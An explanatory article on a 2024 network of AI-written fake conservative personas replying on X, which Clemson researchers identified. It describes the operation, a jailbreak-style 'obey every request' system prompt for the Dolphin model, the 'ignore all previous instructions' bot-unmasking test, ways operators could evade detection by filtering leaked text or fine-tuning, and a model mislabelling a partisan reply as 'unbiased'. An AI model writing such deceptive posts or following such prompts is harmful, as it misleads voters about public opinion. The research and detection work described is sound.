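# The 2024 network of AI-written political replies on X identified by Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill

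## The network, its posts and its audience

In 2024 an unknown operator ran at least 686 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that posed as ordinary conservative Americans. The operator used a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write the accounts' posts. The accounts replied to real users and never started conversations. In political replies, they backed Republican candidates and causes, sometimes favoring one Republican over another.

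Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who direct Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, described the network in *Digital Yard Signs*, a report dated September 30, 2024. Researchers had by then analyzed few large campaigns of AI-written propaganda, though commentators had worried about it since ChatGPT appeared. Kevin Collier of NBC News brought the network to public attention in mid-October with *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, in which he called it the first clearly documented network to use LLMs systematically for political replies. X removed many of the accounts after Collier asked the company for comment.

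### The researchers and their "objects of influence"

Warren is an economist who studies how organizations such as firms, political parties and armies behave. Linvill is a communication scholar who has worked on social media since 2010. According to Clemson University's *Media Forensics Hub* page, they teamed up in 2017 and exposed more than 3 million tweets by Russian trolls, accounts that use a fake identity to deceive. They launched the Hub, which studies online deception, in May 2020.

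Warren thinks counting fake accounts is a poor way to measure an operation like this. In CXOTalk's *How AI-Driven Disinformation Works (and How to Stop It)*, an interview from earlier in 2024, he complained of "too much attention on accounts in general" and proposed looking at "objects of influence" instead. An object of influence is anything the operator tries to make people talk about more or less, such as a real person's account, a website, a hashtag or a story. The choice between a thousand throwaway accounts and five carefully built ones is a question of tactics.

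A year earlier, Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, had worked the same idea into an economic model. Each idea $i$ in a debate has some strength $s_i$, and its prominence is its share of the total:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}$$

Because prominence is a share of attention, an operator can raise a candidate's prominence by strengthening that candidate or weakening a rival. If two candidates have strengths of 4 and 6, the first has 40% of the conversation. Adding one unit to the first candidate's strength raises that share to 5/11, about 45%, while removing one unit from the rival's raises it to 4/9, about 44%. The model also allows for weakening an idea to be harder than strengthening one. An operator can likewise reduce an idea's prominence by weakening it or strengthening its competitors. Before the 2022 Beijing Olympics, accounts linked to the Chinese state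 flooded the hashtag #GenocideGames with unrelated posts so that people looking for criticism of China's treatment of the Uyghurs would have trouble finding it.

The 2024 reply network praised Donald Trump under some posts and attacked his opponents under others. It also fits the model's prediction that an operator seeking modest influence will buy cheap inputs and save expensive, human-made material for when a lot of influence is worth paying for. Linvill and Warren judged the network likely to be inexpensive, certainly compared with the human-staffed troll farms of 2016 and 2020. In the CXOTalk interview, Warren had said he expected this in the coming election because the technology was now "basically turnkey for any motivated actor," including those with little technical skill.

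### Invented conservatives

The network's personas, accounts that presented invented people as real, all had first names and surnames that sounded European. Most had no biography. The rest had short ones with a conservative slant, such as "Girl Mom :)" and "Christ is King!" A less direct example was "prolly listening to lex fridman," which refers to the podcaster. Many profile pictures were simple cartoon characters. Others showed Trump, a traditional nuclear family, a Christian symbol or military imagery. Collier also noticed Pepe the frog, a cartoon meme associated with the far right.

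On many accounts, the banner image matched the profile picture in color or theme, and Linvill and Warren concluded that a human had made at least some of the design choices. AI did the writing, but it probably did not run the whole operation.

The accounts had a mean of 23.8 followers, and most of those followers looked fake too. A small number of the accounts carried the blue check mark that X gives to paying subscribers. The accounts wrote one response per post, picking up whatever issue the post had raised, and did not respond when real users answered. Much of the worry about persuasive AI does not directly apply to this network, because it concerns chatbots that argue with a person at length and adjust as they go.

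### Why reply at all?

An account with two dozen fake followers reaches almost no one by posting on its own page, but a reply appears underneath somebody else's post. X says that replies to public posts are also public, though few people will receive them in their Home timeline, the feed shown when the app opens. The readers are the people who open the conversation. A reply to a senator with a large following can therefore reach the senator's audience for as long as it stays near the top.

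Keeping a reply near the top of a thread is difficult. X's *Conversations Recommendations* describes how the company orders the replies under a post. Replies from accounts the reader follows, and that the original author has answered, come first. Replies from verified accounts come next, followed by all others. Within each group, X uses a machine-learning score that predicts which replies the reader will like, repost, answer or mute. If X used this ordering in 2024, nearly all of the network's accounts were in the last group, and the few that had paid for check marks were in the second. Linvill and Warren give no separate view counts for the paying accounts, so it is unclear whether paying brought their replies more views.

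X has since made it a little harder for accounts to reach other people's audiences through replies. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) describes a July 2026 change that ranks posts and replies higher when they are between people who follow each other. X's head of product said that without it the reply section had felt like a "battleground with people you don't recognize."

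### Timeline and targets

The network's first post appeared on January 23, 2024. The summary of Linvill and Warren's report gives March as the start, which conflicts with the body of the report. The January date is more specific, and NBC News also used January. The discrepancy matters little because output stayed low until mid-June, then rose sharply.

The rise must have come from accounts posting more often, because the network added accounts at a steady rate from its start and each began posting at about the time it was created. At around the time of the rise, the operator switched to a different LLM in June, and Joe Biden and Donald Trump held their televised debate late that month. Replies about the presidential race rose sharply just before the debate, and the network produced more than 1,000 of them on several days afterwards.

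| Target | The network's position | Timing and volume |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential race | For Trump; against Biden, then Kamala Harris and Tim Walz | Low until late June, then several days above 1,000 replies |
| Ohio Senate, Republican primary (March 19) | For Frank LaRose, against Bernie Moreno | Over 1,200 posts |
| Arizona House, Republican primary (July 30) | For Blake Masters, against Abraham Hamadeh | Over 2,800 posts |
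| Pennsylvania Senate | Against Bob Casey | Short spells in May and June |
| Montana Senate | Against Jon Tester | Short spells in May and June |
| Ohio Senate, general election | Against Sherrod Brown | Short spells in May and June |
| Wisconsin Senate | Against Tammy Baldwin | Throughout, apart from a break in May and June |
| World Health Organization pandemic treaty | Against | May |
| North Carolina voter ID law | For | Three spells between late March and early September |

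The rows overlap. In May, the posts attacking Casey, Tester and Brown were the same ones attacking the treaty, because the accounts attacked the three senators over the treaty and only later criticized them more generally. Linvill and Warren sorted posts by searching the text for key terms, so the accuracy of the counts depends on those terms.

The network's choice of targets in Ohio was unusual. In March it posted over 1,200 times to try to keep Moreno, whom Trump had endorsed, from winning the Republican nomination. Moreno won, and by May the network was attacking Brown, his Democratic opponent. Loyalty to Trump can't explain the network's choice in Arizona either, because Trump had endorsed both Masters and Hamadeh.

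News reports grouped the same seven contests differently. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) followed the Clemson report in listing five Senate races, one House race and the presidency. That list includes Ohio twice, for the primary and the general election. Collier instead grouped the Ohio and Arizona primaries together, listing four Senate races, two primaries and Trump's campaign.

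The candidates the network supported did badly in the primaries. LaRose was in third place with 22% when the Associated Press called the Ohio race for Moreno, in a report carried by Newsday (2024). Masters trailed Hamadeh by 25.3% to 29.8% in the partial count given by Axios' *Hamadeh wins CD8 Republican primary* (2024). The November results looked better for the network's side. Trump won, and Ballotpedia's *United States Senate elections, 2024* lists Casey, Tester and Brown among the defeated incumbents. But Baldwin, the senator the network attacked most persistently, kept her Wisconsin seat, as CBS News (2024) projected. These results are not evidence that the network affected the races in either direction. Its few thousand replies were a tiny part of what voters heard about any of these people, and it had given the three defeated senators less sustained attention than Baldwin.

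### What the replies said

The network wrote more than 130,000 posts, but much of this output was about sport. The accounts replied to posts about professional and college football, hockey, basketball and baseball, cheering on a team or looking forward to a player's return. Linvill and Warren call this camouflage, meant to make the accounts look authentic to other users, the platform or both. They do not say what fraction of the posts were about sport. They give totals only for the two primaries, which together account for about 4,000 posts, or 3% of the network's output. The presidential race certainly added many more, but the total number of political replies is unknown.

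The political replies were mostly opinion, and Linvill and Warren found that they rarely contained outright falsehoods. Raw Story's *'For good and for evil'* (2024) quotes one exception, which repeated the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, and accused Harris of lying about it. Still, a fact-checker would have found little to correct. Millions of Americans sincerely believe that "Trump was better on the economy", and that opinion is just as defensible when an LLM writes it.

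The deception was about who wrote the replies. Linvill and Warren think the aim was to make it look as though more real people supported or opposed a candidate or a law than did. A reader might have come away from a thread wrongly thinking that ordinary Wisconsinites were fed up with Baldwin, without believing anything false about Baldwin herself. The personas therefore mattered more than the prose, because readers would have learned nothing about public opinion from the same words if the account had been labeled as a bot.

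### How many people saw them

The 130,000 posts average about 190 per account over eight months. The volume came from the number of accounts, since each one posted perhaps once or twice a day, allowing for those that joined late, as many real people do.

The network's posts drew little engagement by the usual standards of social media. By mid-September they had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or roughly one like or repost for every 23 posts. The average account had received about eight in total.

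Views suggest a somewhat larger audience. Linvill and Warren report that a typical post got "several dozen" views. They give no total, but reading "several dozen" as 30 to 50 and multiplying by 130,000 posts gives about 4 to 6.5 million views. This is a loose estimate. The average post may have had a different number of views from the typical one, and a few replies near the top of very popular threads could have pushed the real total well above this range. The estimate also includes views of the sports posts.

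Several dozen views is more than the average account's 23.8 followers, most of whom were apparently fake. The extra readers must have come from the threads, so replying there brought the accounts some readers beyond their own followers.

The view counts don't show that millions of people saw the replies, because one person can account for many views. According to X's *About view counts*, a person who looks at the same post on the web and then on a phone counts as two views, and authors' views of their own posts count too. Someone who reads political threads every evening could have seen the network's replies dozens of times. View counts also don't show where readers live. A reply about Baldwin could affect her election only if a Wisconsin voter read it, and there is no public figure for how often that happened.

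A spokesperson for Hamadeh told Collier that the campaign had seen an influx of critical messages whenever Hamadeh posted on X, and had not known whom to tell or how to stop it. Campaign staff read the replies more closely than anyone else, so this is little evidence that ordinary voters noticed them. But it does show that the replies reached the operator's intended target, which not every bot network's posts do. The 2024 network drew slightly more engagement than a set of accounts Linvill checked later, which X had blamed on a Chinese bot farm stirring up Americans against AI data centers. "No real humans saw these posts," Linvill said of those accounts, at least 59 of which had no engagement. The Next Web covered the case in *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

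### A sign on the lawn

Linvill and Warren compare each reply to a yard sign that readers notice as they pass through a thread, and the comparison gives their report its title. It explains what such limited exposure could be for. Campaigns have always tried to benefit from the bandwagon effect, the tendency to warm to a candidate who seems popular. A yard sign makes no argument and prompts no discussion, and one by itself does nothing, but a street full of them suggests which way the neighborhood is leaning. On this reading, it matters less that the replies drew little engagement and that the accounts didn't answer back. The comparison is imperfect because a real yard sign shows that an actual neighbor was willing to put it up, and no such neighbor was behind these replies.

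This is a plausible reading of the operator's purpose, but whether the posts changed any minds is a separate question. Linvill told Axios in October 2024 that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. Bots were still a small share of the accounts posting about politics, he said, and whoever a user was arguing with was "probably a real person."

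## How the accounts were found and what leaked text revealed

Linvill and Warren could find the network because its software mistakenly posted some replies in which the LLM described itself or repeated its instructions. According to Collier, the researchers identified many of the accounts from these "broken" posts. They then linked accounts through metadata (information about an account rather than what it writes), the content of the replies and the people each account replied to. Sometimes the accounts repeatedly attacked the same targets together.

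Leaked text is good evidence that an LLM wrote a post, but it doesn't show which other accounts have the same operator. Shared targets and similar wording can link accounts, but real partisans also reply to the same senators and repeat the same talking points. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, cautions that accounts sharing similar content at the same time are not proof of an intent to manipulate. The case for the 2024 reply network is stronger than either kind of evidence alone would make it, because the accounts whose leaked text showed they were automated behaved like the others.

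It is hard to judge how much stronger, because Linvill and Warren do not explain in their report how they grouped the accounts. They don't say how many of the 686 leaked text, how similar two accounts had to be, or how they checked that they had not included real people. They say that the network probably had more members than they found, and that they saw no sign in archived data of earlier members that X had already suspended. They don't describe how they came across the first broken post, but Axios reported that most researchers find such networks by running into a bot or getting a tip from outside.

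DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes a popular test in which X users unmasked bots by telling them to "ignore all previous instructions" and do something silly. One account that claimed to be a disgruntled Democratic voter planning to stay home responded with a poem. The test would have failed on the accounts in the Clemson report because they never answered anyone who replied to them, so a suspicious reader could only wait for them to make a mistake.

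NBC News asked Kai-Cheng Yang, a Northeastern University researcher who was not involved in the work, to review the findings. Yang supported the findings and the method, and added that the accounts often used hashtags nobody else used, another sign of AI writing. One reply carried #VoteFrankLaRose, which Collier could find in only one other post, from 2018. People normally add a hashtag to join a conversation, so an unused one does little for a campaigner. An LLM asked for a tweet will readily make one up because tweets tend to have them. People invent hashtags too, so this is weak evidence for a single post but stronger evidence across hundreds of accounts.

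### What the leaks revealed

On May 7, 2024, one of the accounts replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI and offering to help. Linvill and Warren concluded that the operator seems to have started with OpenAI's technology. This reply alone is not conclusive, because other developers' models sometimes produce the same claim after being trained on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI declined to comment to Collier.

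The evidence for the second model, Dolphin, is much better. From June, the posts often contained its name, in phrases such as "Dolphin here!" Some leaked text also matched a system prompt, the standing instruction that applies to every request, that Dolphin's creator had published. Dolphin is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it without the creator's supervision, and it is tuned to refuse fewer requests than most models.

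Dolphin also tended to add notes explaining how a reply complied with its instructions. Linvill and Warren print several of these:

| Subject of the reply | Instruction mentioned in the leak |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization treaty | Urge others to oppose it, without hashtags or emojis |
| Democrats and elections | Take a right-wing perspective |
| Trump and Harris on the economy | Include hashtags with the candidates' names |
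| Crime and immigration | Do not mention Israel |
| Baseball | Do not mention gambling; keep to the character limit |
| Hockey | Do not repeat the original tweet |

These notes indicate roughly how the system worked. The software gave the model a real user's post, along with instructions on what to say and how to format the reply. It then published the model's reply, apparently without anyone reading it first. The operator had written specific instructions for the treaty but may have relied on a general right-wing stance on other topics, which would explain how the accounts could respond to whatever issue a post raised.

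The notes are the model's own account of its instructions and may be inaccurate. Dolphin also mislabeled its own output, calling one reply an "unbiased tweet" when it praised Trump's economic record and dismissed Harris as a product of misleading media. The notes don't include the operator's reasons either. The ban on gambling in sports replies might have been meant to keep the accounts from looking like betting spam. The reason Israel was off limits is unknown, and Linvill and Warren don't suggest one.

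### The fox8 precedent

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) had already used leaked text to find a group of accounts promoting cryptocurrency on Twitter. They searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

Yang and Menczer checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing things ChatGPT had written. But some of the bot-like accounts they had found through leaked text kept linking to the same three dubious websites, one of them called fox8.news. They collected every account that linked to any of the three, which gave them 1,140 bots, and named the network the fox8 botnet. Linvill and Warren don't mention a similar marker for the 2024 reply network.

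The fox8 bots' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed they were written by a language model. About 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful or negative, so a model that refuses less should produce fewer of them. Yang and Menczer expected operators to move to models without safeguards and to filter out revealing phrases before posting. The operator of the 2024 network did switch to a less restricted model, Dolphin, but its output sometimes included notes and the model's name. A filter that blocked any post containing "Dolphin" or "Note:" would have caught many of the leaks that Linvill and Warren quote.

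### How often leaks expose an account

In the CXOTalk interview, Warren gave a rough estimate of how often prompts leaked in a Russian campaign that used AI to rewrite stolen articles for fake news sites such as DC Weekly. Publishing at that scale requires a lot of proofreading, he said, and perhaps 0.5% to 1% of the time nobody did it and the prompt leaked through. The fox8 bots had a similar rate of about 0.7%, with 1,205 leaks in some 170,500 tweets, or about 150 tweets per bot. The rate for text the bots wrote themselves was probably higher, since more than a third of their tweets were retweets or quotes.

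A small leak rate can expose a large share of a network. Suppose that each post has a probability $p$ of leaking, whatever happens in the others. The chance that none of an account's $n$ posts leaks is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The accounts in the 2024 network averaged about 190 posts each. With $n = 190$, the formula gives:

| Leak rate per post | Accounts that leak at least once | Expected leaks in 130,000 posts |
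|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 1,300 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 650 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 13 |

This is an illustration, and nobody has published the network's real leak rate. Assuming that leaks are independent also probably overstates how many accounts would leak. A badly worded prompt may cause the model to fail repeatedly, which would concentrate the leaks in fewer accounts, and some accounts posted far less than others.

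Still, the bottom row shows how hard it is to hide a large network from anyone searching for leaks. At one leak in 10,000 posts, 98% of the accounts would look clean, yet researchers would have about 13 chances to discover the network. The operator would need a rate below about one in 190,000 to have even odds of leaving no leaks. But with 13 leaks, researchers would have identified almost every account on the final list by its behavior, so it matters that Linvill and Warren don't say how many of their 686 accounts leaked.

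Leaked text also appeared in another campaign, which was linked to Russia. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles that the campaign published between December 2024 and December 2025, and found leaks on 50 of its 84 websites. They flagged 238 articles (9%), although the only sign in 42 of these was stray English. In one article, the model had left a ten-point checklist confirming, among other things, that it had condemned President Macron and written positively about Vladimir Putin.

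Searching for leaked text finds careless operators, but a competent operator can filter that text out before posting. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many AI-run networks exist or how well they are made.

### Finding accounts that do not leak

Software that recognizes AI writing, the obvious alternative, did badly on the fox8 botnet. Botometer, a tool that scores accounts for bot-like behavior, missed almost all the bots. GPTZero, a commercial text detector, gave even the self-revealing tweets scores near zero. Yang and Menczer got better results by averaging the scores from OpenAI's own detector over each account's tweets, but when they tried this method on 1,986 random accounts, it labeled 815 of them bots. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector had particular trouble with short texts, giving high scores to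 "thank you" and "amen".

Detectors have improved a lot since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four and found that the best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Its accuracy largely held up on passages of under 50 words, about the length of a reply on X. It was the only one that could reliably catch AI text while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human text. Even if only 0.5% were wrongly flagged, a million posts by real people would produce 5,000 false alarms, while the 2024 network averaged only about 550 posts a day.

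An operator can also make detection harder by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of the desired style. *When Detection Fails* (2025), which focused on social media posts about controversial and political topics, found that the detectors it tested failed on posts from fine-tuned models. Access to a closely related fine-tuned model was not enough to fix the problem.

In the CXOTalk interview, Warren proposed looking for posts that share the same underlying message. An operator can use an LLM to express one message in a thousand ways, so that no two accounts post the same words. A researcher can use another LLM to reduce each post to its core and see which ones match. Troll farms used to pay people to do the rewording, and Warren said this would have been very difficult to detect at the time. He thinks defenders can match each advantage AI gives propagandists if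 somebody pays for the work.

Regrouping should work well against a campaign that pushes a distinctive story. It would have worked less well against the 2024 reply network, because the network's message often amounted to "Trump is good" or "Baldwin is bad," which millions of real people also post. Regrouping would be more useful for the network's more unusual topics, such as the pandemic treaty, or when combined with evidence about whom the accounts replied to and when.

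Timing can also give bots away. The Insider describes another American network in which about 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024, and a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words per minute, too fast for a human. These signs would have been little help with the Clemson accounts, which joined steadily over several months and posted perhaps once or twice a day.

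Christian Grimme of the University of Münster combined several of these approaches in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (2026). Grimme used GPT to write messages and planted them in real streams of social media posts, so that the correct classifications were known. RoBERTa, an open-source language model, did best of the several detectors Grimme compared. Adding up its classifications by user, time window and topic recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. Grimme then found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity in real posts about the 2024 presidential election.

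A detector can be wrong about many individual posts and still be informative about a group, so adding up its verdicts helps. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written posts and 10% of human ones. A single flagged post proves little, but an account with 190 posts would have about 114 flags if an LLM wrote them all and 19 if a person did. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Transformation*, had already found that unreliable classifiers could reveal a campaign if it spread enough artificial content at once. The 2024 reply network's 550 posts a day might have been too few to stand out across all of X in a particular hour, but adding up the flags for each account might still have exposed it.

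The election result is harder to evaluate than the experiment. Nobody planted those posts, so there is no record of which ones were AI-written, and some of the apparent growth could come from the detector's mistakes. Classifiers of this type also tend to do worse on text from models they were not trained on, as Icard and colleagues note, so one trained to recognize GPT's text may miss Dolphin's.

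### Who was behind it?

Nobody has publicly identified the operator. Linvill and Warren thought that the choice of targets suggested it was not a foreign government, and that the network's size and technical quality made a lone enthusiast "highly unlikely." They concluded that an organized domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely."

The argument from targets is the better of the two. Foreign propaganda tends to follow the interests of the government paying for it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that a Russian network of AI-generated American personas on X, which the US Justice Department disrupted in July 2024, had been posting support for Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia might also like a network that praises Trump, but it is hard to see why Moscow, Beijing or Tehran would care whether Blake Masters or Abraham Hamadeh won a House primary in Arizona, let alone pay for 2,800 posts about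 it. Linvill told Collier that most of the targeting was so specific that a domestic actor was most likely.

This shows whose interests the network served, but not who ran it. An American client could have hired a contractor abroad. A foreign government could also have used local races as cover, although the report identifies no foreign cause that they might have hidden.

The argument from scale is weaker. Linvill and Warren cite the number of accounts, the effort put into their design and the technical expertise involved. But automation lets one person keep hundreds of accounts posting, and they thought the network was cheap to run. The operator used a free model with a ready-made system prompt. Collier found that consumer products could automate similar posting and that public tutorials explained how to set it up, which fits Warren's description of the technology as "turnkey."

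The design work doesn't require a team either. The network added about three accounts a day. If choosing a name, a picture and a matching banner took ten minutes, one person could have kept up in half an hour a day. Getting hundreds of accounts past X's sign-up checks would have taken more time or money, so a casual hobbyist seems unlikely, but a determined one seems possible. Elise Thomas, who found a different pro-Trump AI network on X that autumn, told followers that it could "easily be the work of just one person," DW reported.

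It is therefore reasonable to guess that an American with a stake in Republican politics ran the network, but the evidence doesn't show whether it was a consulting firm or an obsessive individual. X may have been able to narrow it down, since a few of the accounts had paid for their check marks.

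## How X, the model makers and the law responded

X removed many of the accounts after Collier emailed for comment, but it never replied to the email. It is therefore unclear how many of the 686 accounts X removed, which rule it applied, whether it found out who had paid for the check marks, and whether the operator came back with new accounts.

The operator could easily have rebuilt the network after the removals. In the CXOTalk interview, Linvill said that platforms keep sign-up simple because they want new users, so an operator who loses a large share of a network loses almost nothing. This operator had been adding about three accounts a day, a pace that could have replaced a hundred in about a month. The removals also came late, about three weeks before the election and almost nine months after the first post. Linvill and Warren had found no sign of earlier suspensions, so a journalist's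 email, rather than X's own screening, may have prompted the removals.

People who noticed the accounts had no good way to alert X. Hamadeh's campaign did not know whom to contact about the hostile replies. X had a reporting form, and in a June 2024 letter to Senator Mark Warner, Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, wrote that any user could flag a fake identity from the account's profile. But users had to report accounts one by one, which is slow when the network is large. X's *Global Transparency Report* lists 2.6 million user reports of misleading identities in the second half of 2024, or about 14,000 a day, so a few more from one House campaign would hardly have stood out.

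X promised state election officials a direct route for complaints, but Linvill said in the CXOTalk interview, "I don't have the email to anyone at Twitter anymore." He asked any listener who had one to share it. Twitter's moderation staff used to keep in touch with groups like the Media Forensics Hub. Researchers also had to pay a hefty fee for access to X's data, which had once been cheap, according to AFP's *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* (2024).

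### Did X's rules allow the accounts?

X's rules already banned most of what the network did, whether a person or an AI wrote the posts. As Collier wrote, however, they did not explicitly prohibit AI-driven fake accounts.

| What the network did | X's rules in 2024 | X's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posed as people who did not exist | Banned if meant to mislead | Banned if deceptive or disruptive |
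| Used many accounts to influence conversations | Banned | Banned, with a limit of ten accounts per user |
| Sent unsolicited replies in bulk | Banned | Banned |
| Posted AI-written replies automatically | No explicit ban, according to Collier | Banned without X's written approval |

The 2024 rules appear in Fernández's letter and in X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), which reproduces the old policies beside their replacement. The newer rules are in X's *Authenticity* (2025), which X had not changed by November 2026, and its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026. X told California that it had merged three older policies into *Authenticity* without changing any policy language. The comparison it attached shows extensive rewriting, but the new policy kept the bans relevant to this network.

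X allows pseudonyms, so a real conservative could have posted under an invented name with a cartoon profile picture. The operators broke X's rules by running hundreds of such accounts to imitate a crowd. This would have been hard to detect from any single account, since each posted at an ordinary pace.

X's problem in 2024 was therefore enforcement. Fernández assured Warner on June 7 that X's safety teams were alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform. About a week later, the network's output rose sharply.

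X has since added rules aimed at bots that reply. Its *Developer Guidelines* require an automated account to carry a label, name its operator in its biography and link to an account that a human manages. Even a bot with X's approval may not impersonate a person. The 2024 network could not have complied with these rules, because its personas had to pass as real people, but an operator willing to break the old rules would presumably break these too.

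On February 23, 2026, X restricted replies sent through its API, the interface that lets other software post to the platform. Software can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the limit covers the free plan and ordinary paid plans but exempts Enterprise customers and public utility apps. Tammy Baldwin was unlikely to mention one of the network's accounts, so the limit would have stopped its replies to her if the operator had used an ordinary API plan.

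Nobody has established how the operator posted. Software can control a web browser and type replies into X's website as a person would. X forbids this but can enforce the ban only when it detects the automation.

### A test of X's enforcement

Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, tried this method on X and seven other platforms. They created accounts by hand, then used a program called Selenium to log in through a browser and publish material from OpenAI's models. They had the bots post little more than the word "test" to avoid misleading anyone. They checked the accounts regularly from June 10 to July 31, 2024.

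X took no action against the researchers' account or its post. They had about as little trouble there as on Reddit and Mastodon, which rely heavily on volunteer moderators. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three of the researchers' accounts before a fourth succeeded, and TikTok repeatedly required them to solve CAPTCHAs.

This is weak evidence about political bots, because one account posting "test" bothers nobody and its text contains no trace of AI writing. The researchers also excluded replies to other users, and the Clemson network did nothing but reply. Their result shows that X let a scripted browser post that summer, but it is little help in judging how X handled coordinated replies. The Clemson network is better evidence of that, because it was active during the same weeks and apparently lost no accounts.

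### The model makers

OpenAI would not comment on the network. As Collier noted, the company prohibits using its products to mislead people. It can enforce this rule to some extent because its commercial models run on computers it controls. Customers need an account and send their requests through OpenAI's systems, and the company can cut off their access.

In June the operator switched from OpenAI's models to Dolphin, an open-weight model, which put it beyond OpenAI's control. It is unclear whether OpenAI had blocked the operator or the operator left voluntarily. The maker of an open-weight model never receives its users' prompts and has no accounts to close. A company renting computers to the operator could still refuse service, but it would have to know what the operator was doing.

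A provider's ban still affects operators who keep using its models. In June 2026, OpenAI reported a campaign it called Data Center Bandwagon, which used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centers. The Next Web reported that the people behind it usually wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for answers in English, a clue that researchers who saw only the finished posts would have missed.

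Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, said more than OpenAI did. He told Collier that a deceptive political campaign was an inevitable use of the technology and that a model should reflect the values of whoever uses it. He compared LLMs to knives, cars and other tools: "We don't expect a chainsaw to only work on trees, right?"

This argument has some merit. Almost any LLM will write ordinary partisan opinions on request. The network had also run for months before it switched to Dolphin, so it did not depend on Hartford's model.

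Hartford supplied a general-purpose tool, but he also published a system prompt meant "to maximize the uncensored effect." It contains an instruction for Dolphin to obey every request, regardless of ethics or legality. The model and its mother supposedly receive a $2,000 tip each time it obeys, and a kitten dies horribly each time it resists. Linvill and Warren recognized the prompt because some of the network's posts mentioned the tips and the kittens.

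Chainsaws come with guards and brakes, and a manufacturer who removed them and published tips for getting the most out of the modified saw would have trouble calling it neutral. Calling the misuse inevitable doesn't help either, since a foreseeable harm is normally a reason to take more care. Hartford's better defense would be that the operator could have downloaded another model. That is probably true, and it means that restraint by one developer wouldn't have stopped this network, but it doesn't settle whether Hartford should have published the prompt.

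### What American law required

Larry Norden, an election specialist at the Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive nonprofit at New York University, thought the network probably wasn't illegal if Americans ran it. He told Collier in October 2024 that there was little regulation in this area, especially at the federal level, and that the law didn't require bots to identify themselves.

Campaign finance law would not necessarily have exposed the network either. If a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) had hired a marketing firm to run the bots, its disclosure forms would not necessarily show this, Norden said, because a staff member or vendor might do the work. The forms might show a payment to a consulting firm but not what the firm did.

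Norden's remark about bots does not hold in California, which since 2019 has banned the use of undisclosed bots to deceive people in the state in order to influence their votes. But even this law would be hard to apply to the network. The Senate and House races the network targeted were all in other states, although Californians could have read its replies about the presidential race. As originally written, the law also requires an intent to deceive people about both the bot's identity and the content of its message. Intent to deceive about content would be hard to prove for a reply that merely praises Trump's economic record.

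California also passed a law requiring platforms to disclose more about their moderation, and X sued. In March 2025, a federal court permanently barred the state from enforcing parts of the law against X. The company then left the affected sections out of its report on the second half of 2024, when it removed the network's accounts.

Federal agencies were unlikely to step in. They had acted repeatedly against foreign propaganda, but Collier reported that the intelligence community generally did not plan to combat disinformation operations based in the United States.

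### X's enforcement in 2026

X's most prominent recent announcements have also concerned foreign operations. In late August 2026, the company announced that it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). It singled out 200 of them for posts that could manipulate the debate over American AI and energy policy.

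Linvill checked these data-center accounts by searching a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag from the screenshots X had published. The Next Web reported that he found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, which Linvill said was probably too soon for it to gain a following. He called the episode a "non-story."

Stopping an account after three posts reflects fairly well on X's enforcement. Accounts in the 2024 reply network averaged about 190 posts each, so this is a big improvement, although the accounts X stopped may simply have been easier to spot. The announcement is harder to assess because X did not name the accounts, give evidence of their ties to China or describe what the other 199,800 were doing. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, noted that every report he had seen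 on Chinese data-center propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centers. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has companies that depend on data centers.

On October 14, three weeks before the midterm elections, X announced that it had suspended another 13,000 accounts, which it linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that the accounts had targeted politicians "across the political spectrum." X didn't say how many accounts it linked to each country.

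The 2024 reply network was probably domestic, so these totals are a poor guide to how X would treat a similar one today. X's authenticity policy applies to both Americans and foreigners, and X may well suspend domestic networks without announcing it.

### Warren's proposals

Even when X removes accounts promptly, readers can't tell whether the remaining accounts belong to the people they describe. In the CXOTalk interview, Warren attributed this to a conflict between privacy and authentication. A Russian troll can pose as a single mother from Baltimore because nobody can check, but forcing everyone to prove their identity would expose dissidents to authoritarian governments and other users to fraud.

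Warren suggests partial verification, in which a user would prove one fact, such as having an email address at a major American university, and reveal nothing else. A blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter, might store the proof without letting anyone trace it to the user. Someone complaining about Baldwin could then show that they lived in Wisconsin without giving a name, and an operator would need hundreds of such proofs to imitate a crowd.

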